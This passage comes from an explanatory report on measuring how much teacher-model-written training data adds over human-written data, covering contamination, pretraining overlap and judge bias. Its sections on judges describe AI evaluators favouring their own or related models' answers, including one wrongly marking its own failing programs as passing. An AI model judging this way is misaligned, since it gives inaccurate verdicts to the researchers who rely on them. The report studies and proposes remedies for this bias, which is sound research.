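| The same text cut into question-answer pairs | Format, and which tokens carry loss | People, if a person or a fixed rule makes the cuts |
| Human answers to the same prompts | How closely the content fits the prompts | People |
| Those answers, reworded by a model | Wording, plus any steps the model adds or corrects | People supply the content, a model the wording |
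| The student's own answers | The human content is gone | The student |
| A weaker teacher's answers | Another model's knowledge and habits | The weaker teacher |
| The teacher's answers | What the stronger model adds | The teacher |

The differences in the table are rarely cleanly separated. Splitting a chapter into question-answer pairs changes only the format if the questions come from the chapter's headings. If a model writes the questions, it also determines what the student learns to answer, and the set is no longer purely human-written, even though the answers are.

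Rewording the human solutions causes more problems. Chandra and colleagues had their teacher, Gemma-2-27B, reword the solutions while keeping the same logical steps. Their reworded set shows that the wording of human solutions can matter, but making it required the teacher. If the student does the rewording, as Mistral did for Ren and colleagues, the set is still partly model-written, but a developer without the teacher could make it, which should matter more to a risk assessor than whether every word is human. Rewording by the student also makes the next comparison, with the student's own answers, cleaner because the same model wrote both sets and they differ mainly in the human content.

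Keeping only the student's correct answers again skews which problems are in the set. Gemma-2-2B's correct solutions covered 1,295 of the 7,500 MATH problems, presumably the easy ones. Comparing that set with all 7,500 human solutions would mix the effect of authorship with the effects of size and difficulty. Researchers can avoid this by cutting every set to the same 1,295 problems or by keeping the student's wrong answers as well.

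### Is the human-written text human?

Researchers often pay crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to write new material. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries by ChatGPT and on summaries that people had written for the same task before ChatGPT existed. Using the classifier, they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries. Keystroke logs gave this estimate some support, because the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the higher figure runs from 31% to 61%.

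A follow-up later in 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found that the rate of language model use was around 30% on Prolific, a platform for researchers. Asking workers directly not to use language models and showing them the text as an image to prevent copying cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%.

Newer figures for language model use among crowdworkers vary widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted to using a language model. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. These were survey answers from about 50 people on each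 platform, so the rates may not carry over to worked solutions. Still, a dataset that describes its writers only as "crowdworkers" could be almost entirely human-written or mostly model-written.

Researchers don't always check whether the text they collect from crowdworkers is human-written. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing model-written responses. Only five of the 44 had used automated detectors, and the most common clue was an AI-like writing style.

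Text collected from the web, like text from crowdworkers, can be partly model-written. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in the same archive in July. Part of the gap may come from differences in method, since the 10% is the share that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors.

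New pages are much more likely than the average page to be AI-written. Bestvater and colleagues put the share above a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the company Graphite that about half of new articles have been primarily AI-generated since early 2025. On .edu and .gov sites, Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged only about 1% of pages.

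Contamination usually makes the net gain look too small, because some of the "human-written" training is really model-written. Let $c$ be the model-written share of the supposedly human set. If the student's score changes in proportion to the mix, and the hidden model-written examples are as useful as the teacher's, the measured net gain is

$$N_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,N$$

If a third of the human-written set is actually model-written, and the measured gain shrinks in proportion, a true net gain of 6 points would appear as 4. Proportionality is a strong assumption. The measured gain would be less than 4 points if the student gets most of the benefit from the first few model-written examples, and it could be more if workers pasted in careless answers from a poor model.

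The best way to keep model-written text out of the comparison set is to use text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is very unlikely to come from a modern chatbot. An archived copy from before then is better evidence than the date on the page, because site owners revise old pages. For newer text, researchers need to know who wrote it, where, and under what conditions. Logging keystrokes or watching people write helps verify commissioned answers. Detectors are better at estimating the share of model-written text in a large collection than at judging single answers. Veselovsky and colleagues tried an off-the-shelf detector on ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT, and it caught six.

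Preventing AI use can lower the quality of the baseline. On Prolific, summaries that looked human-written kept 31% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 40% for those that looked model-written. Even among the human-looking summaries, workers who had been told not to use language models kept fewer keywords than the others, perhaps because some of them put in less effort. Blocking copy-paste can also lower quality. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were irrelevant or just "yes" or "no".

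### Has the student already read it?

Old text is the least likely to be AI-written, but it has also had the most time to end up in a student model's pretraining data. GSM8K and MATH, for example, were both publicly released in 2021. Their solutions are safely human-written, but a model from 2023 or later may well have been trained on them.

If the student model's pretraining data already included the human solutions, training on them again only repeats that text, while training on the teacher's solutions adds new text. The experiment then compares two rounds of training on human-written text with one round plus model-written text, which makes the human-written data look weak. Mistral's gain of only 2.1 points from GSM8K's human solutions could be due to this repetition, but it could also mean that those solutions were poor training material.

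A model that scores high before training may be poorly suited to comparing two sources of data. Before any training by Chandra and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 53% of the MATH test, compared with 13% for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about five times as many parameters. Qwen's best score was 56% after training on human solutions and 52% after training on Gemma-2-27B's correct solutions. Chandra and colleagues suggest that Qwen was already saturated and overfitted on this kind of problem. That doesn't prove that it had read these particular solutions, since a lot of other mathematics in pretraining could have had the same effect. Either way, it had too little left to learn for a useful comparison.

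An overlap search is the most direct check. The researcher takes strings from the human-written set, say 13 words in a row, and looks for them in the student's pretraining data. This works only if the developer has published the data. Otherwise the researcher can search a public web archive, but a match there shows only that the student could have been trained on the text. An exact search also misses paraphrases and translations.

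In a closed-book test, the student answers questions about a text without seeing it. Yang and colleagues used four-choice questions about their articles and books. GPT-4 answered 51% correctly without the text and 86% with it, and they took this large gap as evidence that the collection was obscure enough for their purpose. But random guessing would score 25%, so GPT-4 either knew something about these texts or could tell which answers sounded plausible. Llama 3 8B, their student, scored 39% without the text. Asking it similar questions about articles written after its training would show how much of that score comes from good guessing.

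These checks conflict because older text is less likely to be AI-written but more likely to have already been used to train the model. Two kinds of text mostly avoid this conflict: old text that never went online, such as a lecturer's private course notes, and new text that the researcher watched people write.

### A worked design: introductory statistics

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a teacher model's solutions add to what instructors have written about introductory statistics. All the numbers in this example are invented.

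The researcher collects 2,600 exercises with full solutions from university course pages that have an archived copy from before November 2022, then uses 2,400 for training and 200 for choosing settings. For the test, statistics instructors write 1,000 new questions in a supervised room without AI tools.

The teacher, a weaker teacher and the student each answer all 2,400 exercises once. The researcher keeps their wrong answers too, so that all the sets cover the same exercises and no human answer key shapes the model-written ones. The student also rewords the instructors' solutions. If a rewording changes the final answer, the researcher restores the original. Chapters from the courses' textbooks serve as raw text, and a fixed rule turns their headings into questions. Every solution ends with an answer line in the same format.

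The instructors' solutions average 120 tokens and the teacher's average 300, so the two sets total 288,000 and 720,000 tokens. To match the token count as well, the researcher trains another student on 960 of the teacher's solutions, chosen at random. For each set, the researcher tries the same 12 combinations of learning rate and number of passes, then trains three students with the best combination.

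| Training set | Average test score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untouched student) | 46 |
| Textbook chapters | 47 |
| Chapters cut into pairs | 49 |
| Instructors' solutions | 54 |
| Instructors' solutions, reworded by the student | 57 |
| Student's own answers | 50 |
| Weaker teacher's answers | 55 |
| Teacher's answers, 960 exercises | 59 |
| Teacher's answers, 2,400 exercises | 62 |

With 1,000 questions, a paired test and a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, the difference between two sets has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The net gain over the instructors' solutions is 8 points with equal examples and 5 with equal tokens. Both exceed the margin, but the 3-point difference from rewording is within it, so the researcher can't be confident that wording mattered.

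The researcher searches a public web archive for the exercises and finds 700 of them. Repeating the main comparison with the other 1,700 gives a net gain of 7 points instead of 8. Prior exposure therefore probably explains little of the result, though it could matter if the search missed many copies.

A developer could find the instructors' solutions online as well as the textbook chapters, and the student could reword those solutions without the teacher's help. The best score available without either teacher is therefore 57, so the net gain from the teacher's answers is 5 points. Against the chapters alone, the net gain would have been 15 points, but that figure would be right only if a developer could find nothing else.

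## How can the test favour the student trained on model-written text?

The test can favour the student trained on model-written text even when the two training sets match perfectly. This is unlikely when a program compares final numbers with an answer key, but much more likely when a judge model grades summaries or explanations. Training on model-written text makes the student write more like a language model, and the judge, itself a language model, may give such writing higher scores.

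### Judges and familiar style

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between pairs of summaries. The models chose their own summaries disproportionately often, a tendency known as self-preference, and it was strongest when the alternative was human-written. When two models each choose their own summary of an article over the other's, at least one of them must be wrong. But the human summaries may have been worse, so a model that chose its own summary over a human's wasn't necessarily wrong.

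Later work found that much of the measured self-preference comes from the judge's uncertainty. A judge that got a hard question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it sometimes picks its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model, and counted as self-preference only the extra preference the judge showed for its own answer. In its reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the effect on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Some of the effect remained, however. On general chat questions, Gemma-2-9B's inferior answers had an average 43.5% chance of winning when Gemma was the judge, 22.9 percentage points more than other models' inferior answers had.

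A judge comparing two students is usually grading other models' text rather than its own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *Who Judges Matters*, where judges from four open model families graded answers by other models, including some from the judge's own family. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three. Familiarity may partly explain this. The judges' perplexity was about 2 on answers from their own family and about 4 on the rest, and adjusting for perplexity reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

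Awuni and colleagues also found that, in their data, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measured which family wrote better answers. To measure such effects, they instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, and a researcher with two students can do the same.

### Judges related to the teacher

A judge can also favour a student because of which model taught it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students. They started from models that had only been pretrained, so that the students would not already have learned from some other model's answers.

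Their preference leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same two students. Let $a$ be a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and $b$ its win rate when the other student's teacher is the judge. Their formula simplifies to

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_1-b_1}{a_1+b_1}+\frac{a_2-b_2}{a_2+b_2}\right)$$

with one term for each student. If the students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the comparisons and the other judge gives that student about 38%. These are the averages over two sets of test prompts:

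| The two teachers, also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The formula detects only disagreement between judges, so the score is zero if both favour the same style. The scores near zero in the last row therefore don't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges.

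Li and colleagues then repeated the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison with judges less closely related to the teachers. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with other judges from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o's student, and to 2.8% with judges from older series by the same companies. Leakage was lowest on mathematics and other questions with definite answers.

These experiments compared students of two different models, so each student had a related judge. In a comparison with a human-written baseline, only the student trained on model-written text has a teacher that could be related to the judge, so any bias favours that student. Li and colleagues found support for this when they replaced part of each training set with human-written data. The leakage rose and fell with the share of teacher-written answers, with no safe threshold.

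The judges couldn't recognise their own students' answers much better than chance, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest won't help. But the answers carried traces of the teachers. A small classifier was right 82.4% of the time about which of the three students had written an answer, compared with 33% for guessing.

### A 59% win rate from equal students

In an invented example, two equally able students write explanations of school statistics problems. In 70% of the comparisons one explanation is clearly better, and each student wins half of these. The other 30% are ties in substance, but the judge gives 80% of them to the answer in the teacher's style. With $t$ for the share of ties and $q$ for the share of ties that go to the teacher-styled answer, the win rate is

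$$W = \frac{1-t}{2} + tq = 0.35 + 0.24 = 0.59$$

A fair judge would have given 50%. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 63%, so the difference looks statistically significant even though the students are equally good.

The same judge can even reverse the ranking. Suppose the student trained on human-written text is better and, in 100 comparisons, wins 40 of the 70 that are clear. The other student wins the remaining 30 clear comparisons and 24 of the 30 ties, for a win rate of 54%.

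### Scoring guides and reference answers

Researchers often give the judge a scoring guide, or rubric, to make its scores more consistent. If they base the guide on the teacher's answers, the scores partly measure how closely a student's answers resemble the teacher's. Suppose the question is why the median suits income data better than the mean, and the teacher's answer defines both terms, works through an example, mentions extreme values and closes with a caution. If the guide gives one point for each of these, a student that writes "a few very high incomes pull up the mean but barely move the median" gets only one of the four points, even though it has answered the question.

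A test can also favour the student trained on human-written text. Kim and Rush used BLEU, which scores translations by their similarity to human ones, so the true advantage of the student trained on the teacher's translations may have been larger than the measured 1.4 points.

Precise criteria don't make the judge neutral either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the programs. When programs failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly marked its own as passing about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models, even though it judged about 97% of all the tests correctly. On HealthBench, a medical chat test with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

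Human-written reference answers can help. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected four human verdicts on each of 1,752 pairs of model answers and measured how often judge models agreed with them. The human raters did not see the reference answers.

| Judge | Agreement without a reference | With a human-written reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
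| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| The smallest Llama judge | 58.7% | 56.8% |

People agreed with one another 67.0% of the time by the same measure, so the best judges had little room to improve. The benefit also depended on the task. For the 70B Llama judge, agreement rose from 64.8% to 73.0% on questions about a supplied text but fell from 65.3% to 62.5% on brainstorming. References written by GPT-4 Turbo helped the judges less than human-written ones did.

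When Lyu and colleagues asked the judges to choose between a human-written answer and a model's, every judge strongly preferred the model's. The researchers think the cause is probably style. A human-written answer is therefore more useful to the judge as a reference than as one of the answers being compared.

The people who write the training data for a human-written baseline shouldn't also write the references. Many of Lyu and colleagues' references came from No Robots, a human-written dataset with its own training portion. A student trained on that portion would already have learned from text in the references' style.

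### Training pairs that resemble the test

A researcher who plans a multiple-choice test may ask the teacher for multiple-choice training questions, while the human-written set consists of forum answers. The student trained on the teacher's questions then practises the test format as well as learning the subject. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call using knowledge about the test during training "training on the test task". They don't consider this malpractice, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

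Even a few examples of the test task in the training data may raise a student's score. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared LLaMA with two chatbots built on it, Alpaca and Vicuna, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Alpaca's training data had no examples of this task, and it scored 3.1% higher than LLaMA. Vicuna's had 33, and it scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA. The chatbots differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the 33 examples caused Vicuna's larger gain. Human-written data can have the same advantage, as when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Super-Natural Instructions and tested it on tasks from the same collection.

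The problem is worse if the training data contains the test questions themselves. A teacher asked to invent exercises may reproduce questions from its own pretraining data. Real conversations with chatbots also contain test questions, because people paste them in. Lyu and colleagues mention that LMSys-Chat-1M, a large collection of such conversations, contains a significant portion of AlpacaEval, one of the tests Li and colleagues used.

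To find such leaks, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared strings, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Not every match is a leak, though. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports a candidate contamination rate of 20.8% for a set of hard MATH problems but doesn't treat all the candidates as confirmed, probably in part because mathematics problems share a lot of stock phrasing. The same rule for identifying leaks should apply to the human-written and model-written sets.

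### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can avoid using a judge when a program can check the answer. They can compare a number with the answer key or run a student's code on test cases. Style then affects the score only if the program can't find the answer in the response, so the program should accept "17", "x = 17" and "seventeen". But the test covers only what a program can check, so it might miss an improvement in how clearly a student explains statistics.

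People can grade explanations without knowing which student wrote them. Lyu and colleagues' graders took about three minutes per verdict at $16 an hour, or roughly 80 cents a verdict, so four verdicts on each of 500 pairs would cost about $1,600. Two graduate-level graders in Awuni and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on only 266 of 400 pairs. Hiding the students' names doesn't hide their style, so graders who like the teacher's style may still favour its student. Hiding names seems to matter very little for judge models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing which model wrote each answer reduced self-preference by only about 8%.

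It costs less to have people grade only a sample, which the researcher then uses to correct the judge. Li and colleagues tried this on answers by students of GPT-4. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured these students than wrongly rejected them. Calibration on a separate set of examples cut the difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Changing the judge's instructions did not help; the difference was then 18.3 points.

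Using a judge from a different model family than the teacher removes the judge's most direct link to it. *CoEval* (2026) excludes any judge from the same company as the model under test. For a distilled student, the researcher should also exclude judges from the teacher's company. This can mean giving up the most accurate judge, and it doesn't guarantee independence. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used models from the Yi and Llama families to keep training and evaluation apart, but acknowledges that the two probably share pretraining data. A judge from an unrelated family may still prefer model-like writing in general. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

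A simple way to check a judge related to the teacher is to compare it with a control judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) includes a test of whether a Claude judge favours students trained on Claude's answers. The test flags a bias only if the Claude judge differs from the control judge in the expected direction and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. This works only if the control judge is neutral, and there may be no neutral judge model when the bias is a general preference for model-written style.

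Rewriting both students' answers into one style before grading has had mixed results. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B remove stylistic features from the answers, and leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But when they tried paraphrasing in the GPT-4 experiment, the bias rose slightly, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing just two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms reduced its preference for that answer when it was wrong. When the judge instead paraphrased the competing answer into its own style, the preference grew. They think the judge picked the answer whose content it agreed with once the difference in style was gone.

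Rewriting can also change the substance. A capable model may correct a mistake or add a missing step, which helps the weaker student more. The rewriter should therefore be unrelated to the teacher, and someone should check a sample of its output. If the teacher's style is clearer, rewriting removes part of what the student learned.

Every student can be given a short training on the test's format to even out their practice with it. This training would use trivial questions, such as the sum of 2 and 3, with answers laid out as the test requires. It matters most for students trained on ordinary web text, because they may not give a valid multiple-choice answer otherwise. The untouched student needs the same training, or the gains of the other two will include the benefit of learning the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues go further and train every model on the same task data before testing.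 Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this idea to 61 models and 24 tests in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*.

The data used for format training can introduce its own bias. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that on reasoning tasks, the same model can score very differently depending on which dataset it trains on before the test. If the teacher writes detailed solutions for the format training, the student trained on human-written text also learns from the teacher, which shrinks the net gain. Short answers generated by a fixed rule avoid this, but they may teach the students to skip their working, which could lower both scores on harder problems.

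## What happens when people and models answer the same prompts?

School mathematics and programming suit this comparison because people have written solutions to thousands of problems, and a program can check the answers without a judge model.

Ren and colleagues used five such datasets. They took 1,000 training examples each from GSM8K, the algebra part of MATH, and ECQA (common-sense questions with written explanations), and 374 from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. HumanEval has no training set, so they trained on one half of its tasks, tested on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The student models were Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B, both already trained to follow instructions, and the teachers were GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

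The table gives each student's score, in percent, on the subject it trained on.

| Training and test set | Student | Untouched | After human-written | After GPT-4's | After Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| MATH algebra | Mistral | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| MATH algebra | Llama | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
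| ECQA | Mistral | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| ECQA | Llama | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| HumanEval | Mistral | – | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| HumanEval | Llama | – | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
| MBPP | Mistral | – | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| MBPP | Llama | – | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |

The model-written answers gave the higher score in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise, so the consistency across comparisons is stronger evidence than most of the individual results.

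The choice of student mattered much more than the choice of teacher. Mistral's average net gain was 8.4 points from GPT-4's answers and 8.0 from Claude's, while Llama's was 2.6 and 2.5. The largest net gains were in mathematics, where training on the human solutions barely improved the students' scores. On ECQA, by contrast, human explanations raised Mistral's score by 17.6 points, and GPT-4's raised it only 4.2 points more.

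### More detail doesn't explain it

Mistral's lower algebra score after training on GPT-4's more detailed solutions fits a wider pattern. Ren and colleagues compared GPT-4's direct answers with two kinds of more detailed answers, one in which GPT-4 solved the problems step by step and one in which it expanded the human solutions into detailed steps. The direct answers were the shortest of the three, and training on them gave the best score in five of six cases.

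Mistral scored 59.7% on GSM8K when trained on direct answers averaging 180 tokens, 57.4% with step-by-step answers averaging 283 tokens, and 50.6% with expanded human solutions averaging 315 tokens. The expanded solutions still did better than the original human solutions, which led to 43.4%, so added detail may help somewhat.

Their preferred explanation is that model-written answers are more familiar to the students. Before any training, both students had lower perplexity on answers written by language models than on human answers to the same questions. To separate the effect of wording from that of content, they had each teacher paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions into a lower-perplexity set and a higher-perplexity set. Training on the lower-perplexity set gave higher scores in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.7 points. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on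 GPT-4 answers with a perplexity of 2.1, and 23.1% after training on answers with a perplexity of 4.7.

This is good evidence that wording matters, but the test doesn't rule out other causes. Claude's lower-perplexity sets have the same scores as its direct answers, so they were probably the originals and the higher-perplexity sets the paraphrases. Rewording a good solution can make it clumsier or introduce a mistake, which would also lower the score. Unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the human text's lower scores unless that text was much less familiar than the paraphrases, because even GPT-4's higher-perplexity answers took Mistral to 54.7% on GSM8K, 11 points higher than the human solutions did.

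Some of the gain didn't require a stronger model. Mistral rewrote the human GSM8K solutions, as it did those for algebra, and 73.7% of the rewrites passed the answer check. Training on them brought Mistral's accuracy to 51.0%. Measured against this baseline, the net gain from GPT-4's solutions falls from 16.3 points to 8.7.

On algebra, Mistral reached 25.7% by training on its own correct answers, about halfway from the human-written result to GPT-4's. On ECQA, however, the same method reached only 58.6%, compared with 68.0% for the human explanations. In many of its "correct" answers there, Mistral had picked the right option for bad reasons.

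GPT-4 also helped in another experiment, where it copied the correct parts of Mistral's answers and changed only the mistakes. The corrected answers averaged 134 tokens, compared with 165 for GPT-4's own answers. After training on the corrected answers, Mistral scored 31.4% on algebra and 40.9% on HumanEval, slightly higher than after training on GPT-4's own answers, and 56.2% on GSM8K, slightly lower.

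### Solutions with wrong answers

Chandra and colleagues used student models that had only been pretrained, so instruction training had not already shifted them toward a chatbot's style. They also tried training on solutions that ended in the wrong answer, in addition to human solutions and a teacher model's correct ones.

The teacher, Gemma-2-27B, attempted each problem 64 times. A program sorted the attempts by their final answers, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem where both existed. On GSM8K they found incorrect solutions for only 594 problems, so each matched set had 594 solutions. The MATH sets were not matched, and the incorrect one had 6,076 solutions.

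These are the best scores, in percent, that each student reached during training. The two untouched columns show the student's score with no examples in its prompt and with four worked examples.

| Test | Student | Untouched, no examples | Untouched, four examples | Human-written | Model-written, incorrect | Model-written, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
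| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 35 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 9 | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69 | 67 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |

Both model-written sets beat the human-written one in seven of the nine rows. The exceptions are Qwen's two mathematics rows, where the model had little left to learn. A larger student, Gemma-2-9B, followed the same pattern on MATH. It scored 30% after training on human solutions, 32% after incorrect model-written solutions and 34% after correct ones.

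Incorrect solutions can be useful because a wrong final answer often comes from a small slip. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if the four must include English and at least one mathematics course. The answer is 9. One of the teacher's "correct" solutions counted the same three programs three times and got 9 by luck. An "incorrect" one is arguably better to learn from, because it divided the problem into the right cases but got 15 by thinking there were six ways to choose two subjects out of three.

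The researchers read 10 of the teacher's "correct" solutions and 10 of its "incorrect" ones. They found fundamental errors in four of the "correct" solutions and only minor problems in six of the "incorrect" ones. The samples are tiny, but they show why the final answer is a poor guide to a solution's quality.

Incorrect solutions were a much worse substitute on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Students scored 16% to 21% after training on incorrect solutions and 34% to 38% after training on correct ones. The net gain can't be measured on Countdown because it has no human solutions.

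### Reworded and deliberately flawed solutions

When Chandra and colleagues trained students on the teacher's paraphrases of the human solutions, Gemma-2-2B's best MATH score rose from 17% to 20%, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 30% to 37%. Gemma-2-9B scored lower when trained on the teacher's own solutions.

The paraphrases lowered the perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, so the "Final Answer" line that the teacher added to at least some of them may explain part of the improvement. The paraphrases also spell out formulas that the human writers left implicit.

 

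Programs have no such line, but rewording them also helped. The teacher was instructed to preserve the exact logic of each human program. Training on the reworded programs instead of the originals raised MBPP scores from 22% to 28% for Gemma-2-2B, from 40% to 45% for Llama and from 28% to 46% for Qwen. Qwen's rise is nearly as large as its net gain from the teacher's own programs. However, the paper doesn't report MBPP scores from before fine-tuning, so the human programs may have lowered Qwen's score and the paraphrases may only have avoided that drop.

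The researchers also asked the teacher for solutions that were wrong at every step. One problem says that 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many lemons 4 gallons need. The flawed solution multiplied the lemons per gallon by the square root of 24. They mixed such solutions with correct ones in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture:

| Training set | Best MATH score (%) | Loss at the start of training |
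|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17 | 0.86 |
| Model-written, all correct answers | 23 | 0.57 |
| 25% deliberately flawed | 18 | 0.55 |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 14 | 0.59 |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 12 | 0.58 |
| 100% deliberately flawed | 8 | 0.59 |

When a quarter of the teacher's solutions were flawed, the student still scored 1 point higher than the one trained on human solutions. When all of them were flawed, it scored 9 points lower than that student, and worse than before training. The starting loss was nearly the same for every mixture, so flawed solutions in the teacher's style were about as predictable to the student as correct ones. Familiar text may be easier to learn from, but that did not make up for training only on flawed solutions.

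### What four examples can do

The results from training on human-written solutions look very weak next to the models' scores before training. With four worked examples in its prompt and no training, Gemma-2-2B solved 17% of the MATH problems, the same as its best score after training on 7,500 human solutions. Llama's scores were also the same before and after training, at 19% on MATH and 39% on GSM8K. Only Gemma's GSM8K score improved, from 25% to 29%.

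Llama can't have learned much arithmetic from four problems, so its jump from 4% to 39% on GSM8K probably came from seeing how to lay out an answer. It may have learned little more than that from the human solutions. Both models learned more from the teacher's correct solutions, which raised scores above the four-example results by 6 points for Gemma and 3 for Llama on MATH, and by 13 for Gemma and 19 for Llama on GSM8K.

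The net gain is therefore real in these experiments, but training on the human-written solutions achieved almost nothing. A training recipe that made better use of those solutions could shrink the net gain considerably.

On MATH, the comparison also depends on reporting the best checkpoint. Chandra and colleagues give average scores for Llama of 17% with human solutions, 18% with correct model-written ones and 15% with incorrect model-written ones. The incorrect solutions lead the human ones by 4 points at the best checkpoint but trail them by 2 points on average. On GSM8K the averages are 25%, 48% and 49%, in the same order, so the advantage of model-written solutions there doesn't depend on choosing the best checkpoint.

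Repeated runs support the MATH result for Gemma-2-2B. Its best scores averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with incorrect model solutions and 22.3% with correct ones, and each varied by less than a point across five seeds. But every run used the same 500 test questions. If we treat the scores as independent, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about 5 points for a difference between two scores. The correct solutions' 6-point lead over human solutions just exceeds that margin, but the incorrect solutions' 2-point lead doesn't. On MBPP, only Qwen's leads clearly exceed the margin for 200 test tasks.

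Llama also did as well when trained on its own correct MATH solutions (23%) as on the teacher's (22%). Gemma-2-2B reached 19% with its own correct solutions, 4 points lower than with the teacher's.

### Fifty problems with long solutions

None of these students had more than 13 billion parameters, and most of the solutions were short. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) used a student with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B, and solutions of about 3,000 tokens. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes out long exploratory reasoning before answering.

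People and the teacher model solved the same 50 competition problems. The people were former competitors, including students, professors and engineers, and the researchers asked them to record their thinking in detail. The test had 256 problems from recent American competitions, and each student model attempted every problem 64 times.

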